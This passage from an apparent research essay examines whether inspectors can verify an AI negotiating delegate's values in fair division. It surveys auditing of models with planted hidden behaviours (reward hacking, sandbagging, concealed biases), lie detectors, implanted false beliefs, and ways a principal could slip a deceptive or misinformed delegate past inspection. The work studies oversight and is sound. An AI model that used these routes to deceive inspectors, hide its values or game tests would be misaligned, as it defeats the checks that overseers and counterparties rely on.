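Honesty pays when the check's accuracy, r, is at least 0.69. The threshold is this high because the penalty is mild. If A lies and is caught, it loses only the 7.1 points it would have gained by being honest, but if A lies and passes, it gains those points plus another 9.

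A harsher rule would make a flagged party forfeit everything. A then does better by being honest if 57.1r ≥ 66.1(1 − r), which is true from r = 0.54, only slightly better than chance. But at that accuracy, the check would wrongly flag an honest A 46 per cent of the time, and A would expect only about 31 points. An honest A can expect at least 50 points only if r is 0.875 or more, so if refusing inspection leads to an equal split, A would do better to refuse a less accurate check.

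Intermediate penalties give intermediate results:

| What a flagged party keeps | Honesty beats the 61/39 lie from | Honest A expects at least 50 points from |
|---|---|---|
| Half of each region | r = 0.69 | any r |
| 39.3% of each region | r = 0.60 | r = 0.60 |
| A quarter of each region | r = 0.56 | r = 0.78 |
| Nothing | r = 0.54 | r = 0.875 |

If the check is right less than 60 per cent of the time, no penalty of this kind can both deter the lie and give an honest A an average of 50 points. Above 60 per cent, some penalty can do both. But an honest A can still get less than a proportional share, because 50 is only the average. With the penalty in the second row, it gets 39.3 points if the check wrongly flags it. Only the equal-split fallback ensures that an honest party gets at least 50, and it needs the most accurate check. A referee with a less accurate check must therefore choose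 between deterring lies and guaranteeing honest parties a fair share.

With money, the referee avoids this choice by refunding the average fine, but without money, a refund to A would have to come from B's share. Forfeiture also gives B a reason to prefer a tool that is quick to accuse A, because B gets the whole cake if the check flags A, even by mistake.

The thresholds depend on the parties' tastes. If A wanted only L and B valued both regions equally, an honest A would get 66.7 points and a lying A could get almost 100. With the equal-split fallback, the check would have to be right about 75 per cent of the time for honesty to pay.

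Checking B as well doesn't change A's threshold if the errors are independent and the referee splits everything equally when it flags either party. A's report then affects the outcome only when B passes. But with r = 0.69, two honest parties both pass only 48 per cent of the time. Each expects 53.4 points, so false alarms remove about half of their gain from adjusted winner.

A single figure for accuracy also hides how well the tool detects lies of different sizes. More generally, honesty pays if lying reduces A's chance of passing the check by a large enough proportion:

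| A's report for L | A's points if it passes | Necessary cut in the chance of passing, with equal split | Necessary cut, with forfeiture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 | 57.6 | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| 70 | 61.5 | 38.1% | 7.1% |
| 61 | 66.1 | 55.7% | 13.6% |

For example, if an honest A passes 90 per cent of the time and the fallback is an equal split, a report of 79 must pass no more than about 85 per cent of the time. A tool seems unlikely to detect a one-point lie this well. A referee would probably have to tolerate small lies and focus on making larger ones unprofitable.

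Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, find a similar conflict in a different setting. Students mark their own home exams, and a teacher can retest some of them in class. Suppose that grades run from 0 to 1 and a retest always reveals a student's true score. The teacher can give everyone at least 0.5, retest some of the students who claim more, and give proven liars zero. Honest students then never get less than they deserve. A 37.5 per cent chance of a retest removes any gain from falsely claiming 0.8, because a liar would expect 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5, which they could have had without lying.

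If a retest is noisy, an honest student can score badly and appear to have lied. Meir and colleagues therefore no longer require that honest students never lose out, only that they get at least what they deserve on average. Their simplest mechanism for noisy retests achieves this by raising some students' expected grades above their true level, by up to a quarter of the scale. It also has to allow negative grades. Meir and colleagues conjecture that if grades can't go below zero, no mechanism does better than a mixture of retesting everyone and giving everyone full marks. A teacher can raise one student's grade without reducing another's, but the referee has only one cake to divide, so giving one person more leaves less for the others.

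A referee could instead adapt the division rule to the tool's accuracy. Ball and Kattwinkel study a seller who has imperfect tests of which group a buyer belongs to and sets prices to suit their accuracy. As the tests improve, the most profitable mechanism changes gradually from the usual one without verification to one that captures the buyer's full value. A referee with a weak tool could similarly choose a rule that responds less to the reports. The parties would then have less to gain by lying, but would also benefit less from their different tastes.

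Repeated checks could also make up for a weak tool. If a tool is right 60 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority verdict of seven checks is right 71 per cent of the time, above the 0.69 threshold. But a tool that misreads A's delegate once will probably misread it the same way again, so the seven checks would need to use methods that fail for different reasons.

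## Can present tools tell what an AI system values?

Inspectors who want to know what a neural network values can watch what it does, ask it, look at its internal activity or study its training data. These methods rely on different evidence, so they may fail for different reasons. Suppose A's delegate is a neural network, and B's inspectors want to know whether it values L at 80 points, as A does, or at 61.

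### Watching and asking

In a behavioural test, inspectors put the model in a situation and record what it does. One well-chosen offer can distinguish a delegate that values L at 80 points and R at 20 from one that values them at 61 and 39. The inspectors let the delegate choose between all of R and 40 per cent of L. The first delegate takes the share of L, which is worth 32 points to it. The second takes R, because the share of L is worth only 24.4 points to it. Each further offer can halve the remaining range, so seven offers are enough to place the value of L within one point.

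But these choices show only how the delegate behaves during the test. A delegate that values L at 80 but is posing as one that values it at 61 can take whatever a party at 61 would take. An innocent choice therefore doesn't rule out different behavior in other conditions, though a revealing one does show that the model will act that way in some. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar concern about the alignment benchmarks that AI companies publish, which test whether models behave as intended. A high score may mean only that training taught the model to do well on benchmarks.

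The inspectors could also ask the delegate for its weights. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) tested whether language models can answer such questions. The experimenters trained models to make choices, such as which of two condos to buy, for imaginary agents who each gave every attribute a particular weight. They inferred the weights a model had learned from its choices in new cases. They then gave it ten more decisions for each agent and asked it to report only how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They concluded that models can describe the processes behind their decisions. However, a model that hadn't fully learned an agent's weights might have kept some common-sense ones, which it could then guess without any special knowledge of itself.

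*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a similar design. Each character has five random weights between −100 and 100, scaled so that the largest has an absolute value of 100. The model makes decisions for the character in one conversation and reports the weights in another, so it can't infer them from a decision it has just made. On this scale, A's true valuations would be 100 and 25, and the misreported valuations would be 100 and 64.

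Such reports are close to what a division needs, and a delegate, like these models, decides on someone else's behalf. However, the experimenters already knew the weights, having chosen them, and the models had nothing to gain by misstating them. An accurate report shows that a model can describe its weights, but A's delegate might not describe them accurately when an extra 9 points depend on its answer. If a report is inaccurate, the model may be lying or may not know its weights.

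### Looking inside

A probe is a small classifier applied to a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results, and a high total counts as a detection. Inspectors find the weights from examples whose correct labels they know. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes detected when "sleeper agents", models with a concealed tendency to misbehave in certain circumstances, were about to do so.

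To build a probe for valuations, inspectors would need networks whose valuations they already knew, just as the brain-scan classifier needed labelled scans. They could create such networks by training delegates to use chosen valuations, but a probe that works on those delegates may misread a delegate that acquired its values differently.

Even an accurate probe may not show whose valuation it has found. A delegate about to bargain with B would benefit from tracking B's tastes, so its activations may contain both valuations, 80 and 60. To learn which number drives the delegate's choices, the inspectors would have to alter the activations and see whether the choices change. If a probe finds nothing, the inspectors may have trained it on the wrong examples or applied it to the wrong part of the network.

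Inspectors can also try to list everything a network represents, rather than look for one thing. They often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature stands for one idea, such as AI regulation. An active feature suggests that the idea has some part in what the network is doing, but doesn't show whether the network favours it. If no suspicious feature appears, the autoencoder may just lack a feature for the relevant idea.

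Training data can show what a model could have learned. If A's developers trained the delegate on thousands of negotiations in which it understated its interest in L, B has good reason to be suspicious, although the delegate may not have learned to do so. Data without such examples are only mildly reassuring. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours in some of their models by training them on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had supposedly behaved that way. The documents described the behaviour instead of demonstrating it, so an inspector looking for demonstrations of bad behaviour could have missed them.

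### Looking for planted behaviours

Researchers can test these methods by planting a goal in a model and asking people who don't know the goal to find it. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the automated system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a fourth that could only send it prompts did not. Sheshadri and colleagues mention another such test from the same year, in which investigators who could only prompt the models failed to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

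Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator, which they could run repeatedly on many models. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. The behaviours included flattering users, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways and used two kinds of training to stop the models from admitting to it, which produced 56 models.

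The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating and change that model's instructions, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Getting the model to continue pieces of raw text | 58.0% |
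| Getting the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't involve looking inside the network. In each case, an auxiliary model wrote a varied set of prompts for the investigator. When the investigator had to write the prompts itself, these tools were no better than ordinary chat.

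Internal tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against admissions. One such model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when it discussed specific laws. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed it towards AI policy. With the stronger training against admissions, however, internal tools slightly lowered the investigator's average success rate. In the hardest group of models, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

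Sometimes the investigator failed to use good evidence that a tool had exposed. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers needed to pass the tests. The autoencoder showed features for programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not discover the faking. A more capable investigator might have recognised the significance of those features, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to need less help using their tools.

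The experiment provides less information about false alarms. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would accuse a model that had none. Even a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. The tool for making models more honest also often made them confess to misalignment they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these leads. A would want to know how often honest delegates fail such an audit before accepting one.

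### From one quirk to a whole valuation

An investigator looking for a planted quirk can stop after finding it, but inspectors certifying a valuation must also show that nothing else affects the delegate's choices. Even if they confirm that the delegate values L at 80 across a hundred ordinary offers, it may still give up L for little in return when B threatens to walk away, or put a large value on a small plot that nobody mentioned.

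Planted quirks may also be unusually easy to find. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they instilled each behaviour through narrow additional training, which tends to change a small, readable part of the network. Values that emerge throughout training could be more diffuse.

Also, an investigator in these audits succeeds by describing a behaviour in words, such as "favours Russia's interests", and needn't measure how much the model would sacrifice for those interests. In the cake example, "favours L" correctly describes a delegate at 80/20, one at 61/39, and B itself at 60/40, so an investigator could be right about all three without helping the referee divide the cake.

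The number of measurements needed grows with the size of the resource. If a cake has 20 regions and their values add up, inspectors need 19 independent numbers to describe a valuation. If the delegate wants some regions only in combination with others, inspectors have to consider more than a million possible bundles and can test only a tiny fraction. They would have to assume a simple pattern and hope it holds for the rest.

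### More readable neurons

Inspectors could read a network more easily if they could do so directly, without first training an autoencoder. For years this seemed hopeless because individual neurons, the network's basic units, appeared to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, a project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of a language model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

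Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had been too pessimistic. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Some of the apparent confusion comes from neurons whose role expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters together. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how weak activations are treated and what counts as a single job.

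Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in a related model. Another model could use a description to distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons still responded to a mix of concepts.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output, as well as what activates them. One neuron responds to questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

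These findings are already useful for audits. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap compared neurons in specially trained models with the same neurons before that training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also tested methods meant to make models forget hazardous knowledge, and found that most seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Someone who only asked those models questions could have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

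But a list of what every neuron does doesn't give the delegate's utility function. Suppose the inspectors have identified one neuron for region L, another for region R and a third that makes the delegate accept an offer. To learn the delegate's valuation, they also need to know what fraction of L activates the third neuron as strongly as all of R does. If that fraction is a quarter, the delegate values L at 80. The fraction depends on every path between the three neurons, and it may change with the wording of the offer or the stage of the negotiation.

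A model's output may depend on a great many paths through its neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports how many neurons models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. Researchers can trace some of these paths. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons describe a model's computations about as compactly as the features from sparse autoencoders do, and presents a method for following chains of neurons to an output.

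Small errors also matter more in measurement than in description. When Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and replaced its strongest activity with a simulation based on its description, they recovered 73 per cent of the performance that such a simulation could have restored. This is strong evidence that the descriptions are broadly right, but an error of similar size in the delegate's weight for L could hide the whole misreport, because 61 is 76 per cent of 80. Errors in thousands of neurons might cancel out, but they might also be biased in the same direction.

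Inspectors may not need to add up all these contributions. Shone and Dunlap steered models with individual neurons about as well as with trained methods. Inspectors could use the same technique to strengthen or weaken the neurons that seem to raise the delegate's valuation of L, and repeat the offers of R against slices of L. If the delegate's choices shift as expected, those neurons probably help determine its valuation. This would be better evidence than the neurons' labels alone, though it would cover only the kinds of offers the inspectors tried.

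### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

AI companies can use all these methods on their own models, with full access to the weights and training data. But they usually ask whether a model has any seriously harmful goals, which is a much coarser question than what its valuation is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour widely but has gone unnoticed. The company bases this conclusion on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its tests of them.

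Anthropic claims only that each of these makes hidden misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and it draws its stronger conclusion from combining them. As with repeated checks of a delegate, combining them adds much only if they wouldn't all be wrong for the same reason. They might all fail if a system with something to hide behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or has learned to escape inspectors' detectors. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

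METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October 2026 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also agreed that the risk was low but warned that the tests could miss misaligned reasoning.

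The 2026 review was fairly brief, and the reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. After seeing examples that the company left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. B would face the same problem if A chose which parts of an inspection to show B.

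The reviewers thought the risk was low mainly because the system was far too weak to cause a catastrophe. That also couldn't reassure B, because a delegate that weak can still claim to value L at 61.

### How precise does a reading need to be?

How precise the tool's readings must be depends on how the referee uses them. Suppose the referee ignores what the parties say and feeds the readings into adjusted winner. If the tool reads B correctly but puts A at 70 instead of 80, A gets 61.5 points and B gets 53.8. If it puts A at 90, A gets 53.3 and B gets 60. Each party does better than with an equal split in both cases, so accidental errors of 10 points would be tolerable, but a reading of 61 would do as much damage as the lie.

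A referee could manage with an even cruder tool, one that shows only whether a party values L at more or less than 70 points. A values it at more than 70, and B at less. The referee first gives each party half of each region, then proposes that A trade its half of R for 3/14 of L. A ends up with 5/7 of L, and each party has 57.1 points, exactly as under adjusted winner with honest reports. Anyone who values L at more than 70 would gain from A's side of this swap, and anyone who values it at less would gain from B's side. If either party may decline the swap, a wrong reading can't leave anyone with fewer than 50 points.

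The readings would still be worth manipulating because they determine the terms of the swap. If A's delegate appeared to value L at 62, the referee might set the terms at 61, halfway between the two apparent valuations. A would then get 82 per cent of L and score 65.6 points, while B would score 50.8.

Even the cruder tool would have to determine whether the delegate values L more than 7/3 times as much as R. The audits of planted behaviours don't measure relative values like this. The experiments in which models report their own weights do, but the models in them have no reason to distort their answers.

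Researchers could combine the two designs by training some delegates to value L at 80 and others at 61, rewarding some of the first group for passing as members of the second, and asking investigators to sort them. If they included plenty of honest delegates, they would also learn how often the investigators raise false alarms.

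## Can a delegate pass inspection because it has been misinformed?

Inspectors can expose a lying delegate by finding a difference between what it reports and what it believes. But if A sends a delegate that wrongly believes A values L at 61 points, its report of 61 matches its belief. The delegate has not lied, yet B loses as many points as it would to a deliberate misreport.

In the LessWrong discussion of George Hotz's 2023 debate with the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, one commenter suggested that AIs could settle their disputes through negotiator programs. Another replied that each AI would send a negotiator that didn't know its principal's true goals but would extract as many concessions as possible, and that the AI would break the agreement later. Such a negotiator could be wrong about its principal's intentions as well as its principal's tastes, and might sincerely promise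 that its principal will honour the result.

The second commenter answered that deceiving others about whether a verdict will hold starts another wasteful conflict, which the parties would also be better off avoiding. That gives A and B a reason to want a safeguard, but A still gains by cheating if there isn't one.

A delegate can be misinformed in several ways:

- It may have false beliefs about its principal. For example, it wants A to get whatever A values, but thinks A values L at 61.
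- It may have false beliefs about its own values. It describes itself as valuing L at 61, but makes choices as if L were worth 80.
- It may not know its principal's values and never ask. A tells it to bargain on the basis of 61 and 39, and it doesn't look into where those numbers came from.

Inspectors can catch a delegate that is wrong about its own values by offering it the earlier choice between all of R and 40 per cent of L. It takes the share of L, which doesn't fit its description of itself. A delegate with false beliefs about A and one that just follows A's numbers both take R, as a party at 61 would.

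### Detecting lies and detecting falsehoods

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the speaker believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. To test lie detectors, they trained 13 models whose hidden beliefs were visible in their written reasoning. One denied knowing the user's gender, but when it translated the user's message into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose feminine endings. A delegate that consistently believes A values L at 61 would not contradict itself like this.

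The detectors were often unreliable even on real lies. Cooney and colleagues measured their balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5. Three detectors used the model's activations or the probabilities it gave to possible answers. They scored between 0.81 and 0.85 on models instructed to lie, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on models trained to lie. A fourth detector, a model that read the written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the models trained to lie, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

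*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes probes that look only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model itself believes to be false. Under this definition, a model can count as believing a statement if it does well on training data that requires accepting the statement as true. A delegate that has thoroughly learned from its training data that A values L at 61 therefore counts as believing it, and its report isn't a knowing falsehood.

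Inspectors can detect a lie by comparing the delegate's report with its beliefs, which requires access only to the delegate. But if the delegate sincerely reports something false, they can detect the error only by comparing the report with A's actual values. That requires some access to A, which the delegate was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Self-deception in people

The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers proposed in 1976 that people evolved to deceive themselves because it helps them deceive others. Someone who believes a falsehood doesn't show the stress of lying or have to keep two versions of events in mind. *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load* reports some support for this. Participants who had deceived themselves said they had used less mental effort than those who had deliberately deceived someone else.

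Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, tested the theory on 73 first-year students in London, nearly all of whom had first met their tutorial group within the previous three weeks. After one tutorial, each student privately predicted everyone's grade on the next assignment, including their own, and earned £1 for each correct prediction. Classmates tended to overrate the students who overrated themselves. Controlling for actual performance, the correlation was 0.31 for grades and 0.42 for rank within the group. The correlations were no weaker six weeks later, when the students knew each other better.

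These correlations don't show that self-deception caused the classmates' mistakes. The students' predictions of their own grades were almost uncorrelated with their actual grades (0.03), so many of them may have been guessing rather than deceiving themselves. A rival theory is that people hold flattering beliefs because they benefit directly, for example through improved well-being, and that any effect on others is a by-product.

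Even if Trivers is wrong about people, a principal with a delegate could use the strategy he described, and at less of a disadvantage to itself. Principal A can give the false belief to its delegate and still know the truth, whereas a person who is self-deceived no longer knows it.

But A can still lose points because of the delegate's ignorance. Suppose B turns out to value L at 65 instead of 60. A liar who discovered this in time could raise its report from 61 to 66 and get 61.1 points. A delegate that sincerely believes 61 is correct would still report 61, lose most of L to B, and leave A with only 36.5 points.

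### How deeply models hold implanted beliefs

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models really believe false facts that researchers implant in them. The 24 facts ranged from plausible news to obvious errors. Writing a false fact into the model's instructions produced shallow beliefs that the model abandoned when challenged. Training the model on thousands of invented documents that treated the fact as true worked much better.

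For example, one model learned from such documents that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and used that temperature when it wrote code for a smart oven. The researchers warned models that their recent training included something false and told them to reason from first principles. They also had a second model argue against the false belief over four turns. Most of the beliefs survived both challenges. Giving a model more time to reason made little difference, and it changed its answer partway through its reasoning in at most 10 per cent of cases.

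Beliefs that contradicted basic knowledge were more fragile. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as wrong when the researchers asked the model to criticise a passage that stated it.

Slocum and colleagues also looked inside the models using ordinary truth probes, which are trained to separate true statements from false ones. The probes classified most of the implanted falsehoods as true and the true facts these had replaced as false. In a stricter test, they implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes identified most of the false facts, but missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five plausible ones about earlier events.

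A false belief about A's tastes would probably resemble the ones the probes missed, since nothing in a model's general knowledge contradicts the claim that A values L at 61. A new delegate may also have no earlier belief about A to overwrite, so an ordinary briefing document might be enough to mislead it. But this evidence is indirect, because the experiments implanted isolated facts about the world, not beliefs about a principal's preferences.

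Implanting a belief can also have side effects that inspectors could look for. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, implanted five false claims in a model and raised its belief in them from about 10 out of 100 to between 82 and 93, depending on the method. When they used the standard method to give related models hidden behaviours, the models also became confused about what was real, and the average probability they gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. Their preferences among unrelated things became much less consistent, which would be a warning sign in a negotiator. But these signs aren't reliable, because a model that learned from the invented documents at an earlier stage of its training showed almost no such confusion.

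### Delegates that are wrong about themselves

A delegate can misjudge its own values without anyone misleading it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the predictions with what the models did. The correlation was only 0.04 when the models had just a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Asking the same models about AI agents in general gave a slightly higher correlation, 0.28. Asking a model about itself mainly made its answers more flattering.

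Models did better in the earlier experiments where they reported weights that researchers had trained into them, so an honest delegate may know some of its values much better than others. Blandfort and Pawar also found that an outside model could predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself could when both had the same record of its past behaviour. B should therefore give more weight to a delegate's choices than to its account of itself.

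However, a false belief about oneself can partly come true. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each model's examples all expressed one belief about the self, such as being incapable or being lovable. In other kinds of situations, the models then chose answers that fitted this belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often. The belief also affected unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained to see themselves as incapable claimed ignorance roughly three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. Models trained to see themselves as worthless stated their own needs less often.

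Beliefs about identity can have a similar effect. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tend to prefer the name of whichever model they currently believe they are. So a delegate that has learned to think of itself as caring little about L might start to bargain that way. Its choices would then match its description of itself, and it would no longer be mistaken about its own values, but those values would differ from A's.

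### Possible safeguards

B could insist on examining A as well as A's delegate. If A is an AI that can reveal its own valuation, this would show whether A had misinformed the delegate, but A would then hardly need one. Less intrusively, B could ask A whether it has told its delegate the truth, and check only that answer for lying.

The inspectors would need a lie detector that works on A. In the earlier example where a flagged party falls back to an equal split, the check had to be right about 69 per cent of the time for honesty to be the better strategy. Of the detectors that Cooney and colleagues tested on models trained to lie, only the one that read the models' reasoning did better than that, and human principals have no written reasoning. Even a perfect lie detector would miss a principal that is sincerely wrong about its own values. It could also miss a principal that had someone else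 brief the delegate and deliberately avoided learning what that person said.

A provenance check would examine how the delegate acquired its beliefs. The inspectors would need the original model as well as the finished delegate, and preferably its training data and briefing documents. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 models that had narrow additional training, including 20 with implanted false facts, with those of the original models on unrelated text. An AI investigator that saw the differences did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as investigators that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But the strength of these traces depends on how the developers trained the model, so finding none doesn't prove that the delegate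 is sound.

An honest A would also teach its delegate about its tastes, so a provenance check might show that the delegate learned a value of 61 for L without showing that 61 is wrong. The check also can't show what A left out, so it offers little protection when the delegate never asked for the missing information.

A and B could instead have someone they both trust build A's delegate. The builder would need to interview A and see A's records. The builder could make sure that the delegate asks about A's values and test whether its choices match its description of itself. But if A convincingly reports 61 to the builder, the delegate will have the same false belief about A as before, and B may trust it more because of who built it.

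A delegate that doesn't know its principal's values could also gather its own evidence, which is the most direct remedy. It would need to question A and study A's past choices, without A deciding what it sees. Slocum and colleagues found that models largely gave up their implanted beliefs when a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, which worked much better than arguing with them. But a detailed false account had a similar effect on models with no implanted beliefs, so a delegate that sees only what A has selected could easily be misled again. Evidence about A wouldn't correct a delegate's mistakes about its own values.

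The best evidence would come from choices A made before it knew there would be a division, when it had to give up one thing it valued to get another. To look like a party that values L at 61, A would have had to keep choosing all of R over 40 per cent of L, losing 12 points each time. If A won't open its records, the parties can treat this as a refusal of inspection and split each region equally. Divorcing spouses have made such choices for years, but parties dividing resources that nobody has reached yet may have made few that show how much they value those resources.

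## What stops a party from building a delegate with more convenient values?

A misinformed delegate has a false belief about what A wants, which evidence about A might correct. A can avoid this risk by building a delegate that has no beliefs about A and wants L and R in the proportions 61 to 39. This delegate describes its values accurately and acts on them, so it would pass any lie detector. It wins A the same 66.1 points under adjusted winner as the lie would.

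### Why choosing a delegate amounts to reporting

Suppose that inspectors never make mistakes, and that the division has three steps:

1. Each principal, who alone knows its own valuation, builds a delegate with any valuation it likes.
2. The inspectors read the delegates' valuations.
3. A fixed rule divides the cake according to those readings, and each delegate hands its share to its principal.

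Suppose each principal writes the same valuation on a form instead of building it into a delegate. The rule receives the same numbers, so it produces the same division and every principal gets the same points. Perfect inspection makes no difference because it establishes only what the delegates want, while the division is supposed to depend on what their principals want.

No deterministic rule that depends only on the delegates' values can both give every principal a dominant choice of delegate and always give each principal a proportional share by its own valuation. A dominant choice is a delegate that is best for the principal whatever delegates the others send, and it need not be an honest one. Suppose such a rule existed. By the revelation principle, a mediator could ask the principals for their true valuations, build their dominant delegates and apply the rule. This would be a deterministic,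 truthful mechanism that is always proportional, which Tao's theorem rules out.

Even when the principals have no dominant choice of delegate, any stable pair of delegates gives both of them a proportional share, as with ordinary reports to adjusted winner. But the principals have to predict each other's choices to reach a stable pair, and one of them may still take nearly all the gain from their different tastes.

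The argument also assumes that A can build any delegate it likes at no cost, and that A gets the delegate's share afterwards. Most possible remedies are meant to make one of these assumptions false.

### The advantage of being inspected first

Economists call the use of an agent whose aims differ from one's own "strategic delegation". The idea goes back at least to Thomas Schelling, who pointed out in 1960 that people can strengthen their position by signing a binding, public contract with a third party. For example, a homeowner who would accept $300,000 might hire an agent whose contract forbids any sale below $350,000. Buyers who have read the contract know that offering less is pointless.

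Inspection can give a delegate the same power. Suppose A knows B's tastes, and the inspectors publish their findings on A's delegate before B builds its own. A sends a delegate that almost copies B's valuation. An honest delegate is then nearly the best B can send, and it leaves nearly all the gain to A. If B goes first and knows A's tastes, it can do the same to A. Each party therefore wants the inspectors to examine its own delegate first.

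A and B could remove this advantage by sealing both delegates before anyone inspects either. Michael Katz showed in 1991 that if nobody can see the agents' contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegation as without it, but later work found exceptions. *Unobserved Delegation* (Fershtman and Kalai, 1997) describes situations in which a principal benefits from committing itself through an agent even when others can't observe the arrangement. The benefit depends partly on how likely others are to find out and whether the parties meet repeatedly. *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (Kockesen and Ok, 2004) finds that principals may delegate for purely strategic reasons in quite general conditions, even when their contracts are secret. Where Katz's result applies, sealing the delegates only returns A and B to the ordinary problem of misreporting.

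### How people behave when they delegate

People may also find it easier to cheat through a delegate than in person. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, showed 597 people ten die rolls and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so anyone who reported a 2 as a 6 gained four cents. About 95 per cent of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. The others had to let a simple program report for them, and their honesty depended on how they instructed it:

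- About 75 per cent were honest when they had to specify which number the program should report for each roll.
- About 50 per cent were honest when they trained the program by choosing one of three sets of example reports.
- About 15 per cent were honest when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were very similar. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions make cheating feel less wrong, because people can get the program to cheat without telling it how. Setting the dial is the most similar of these methods to choosing a delegate's values. Someone who would be ashamed to write 61 on a form might feel comfortable picking a delegate that "also cares about R".

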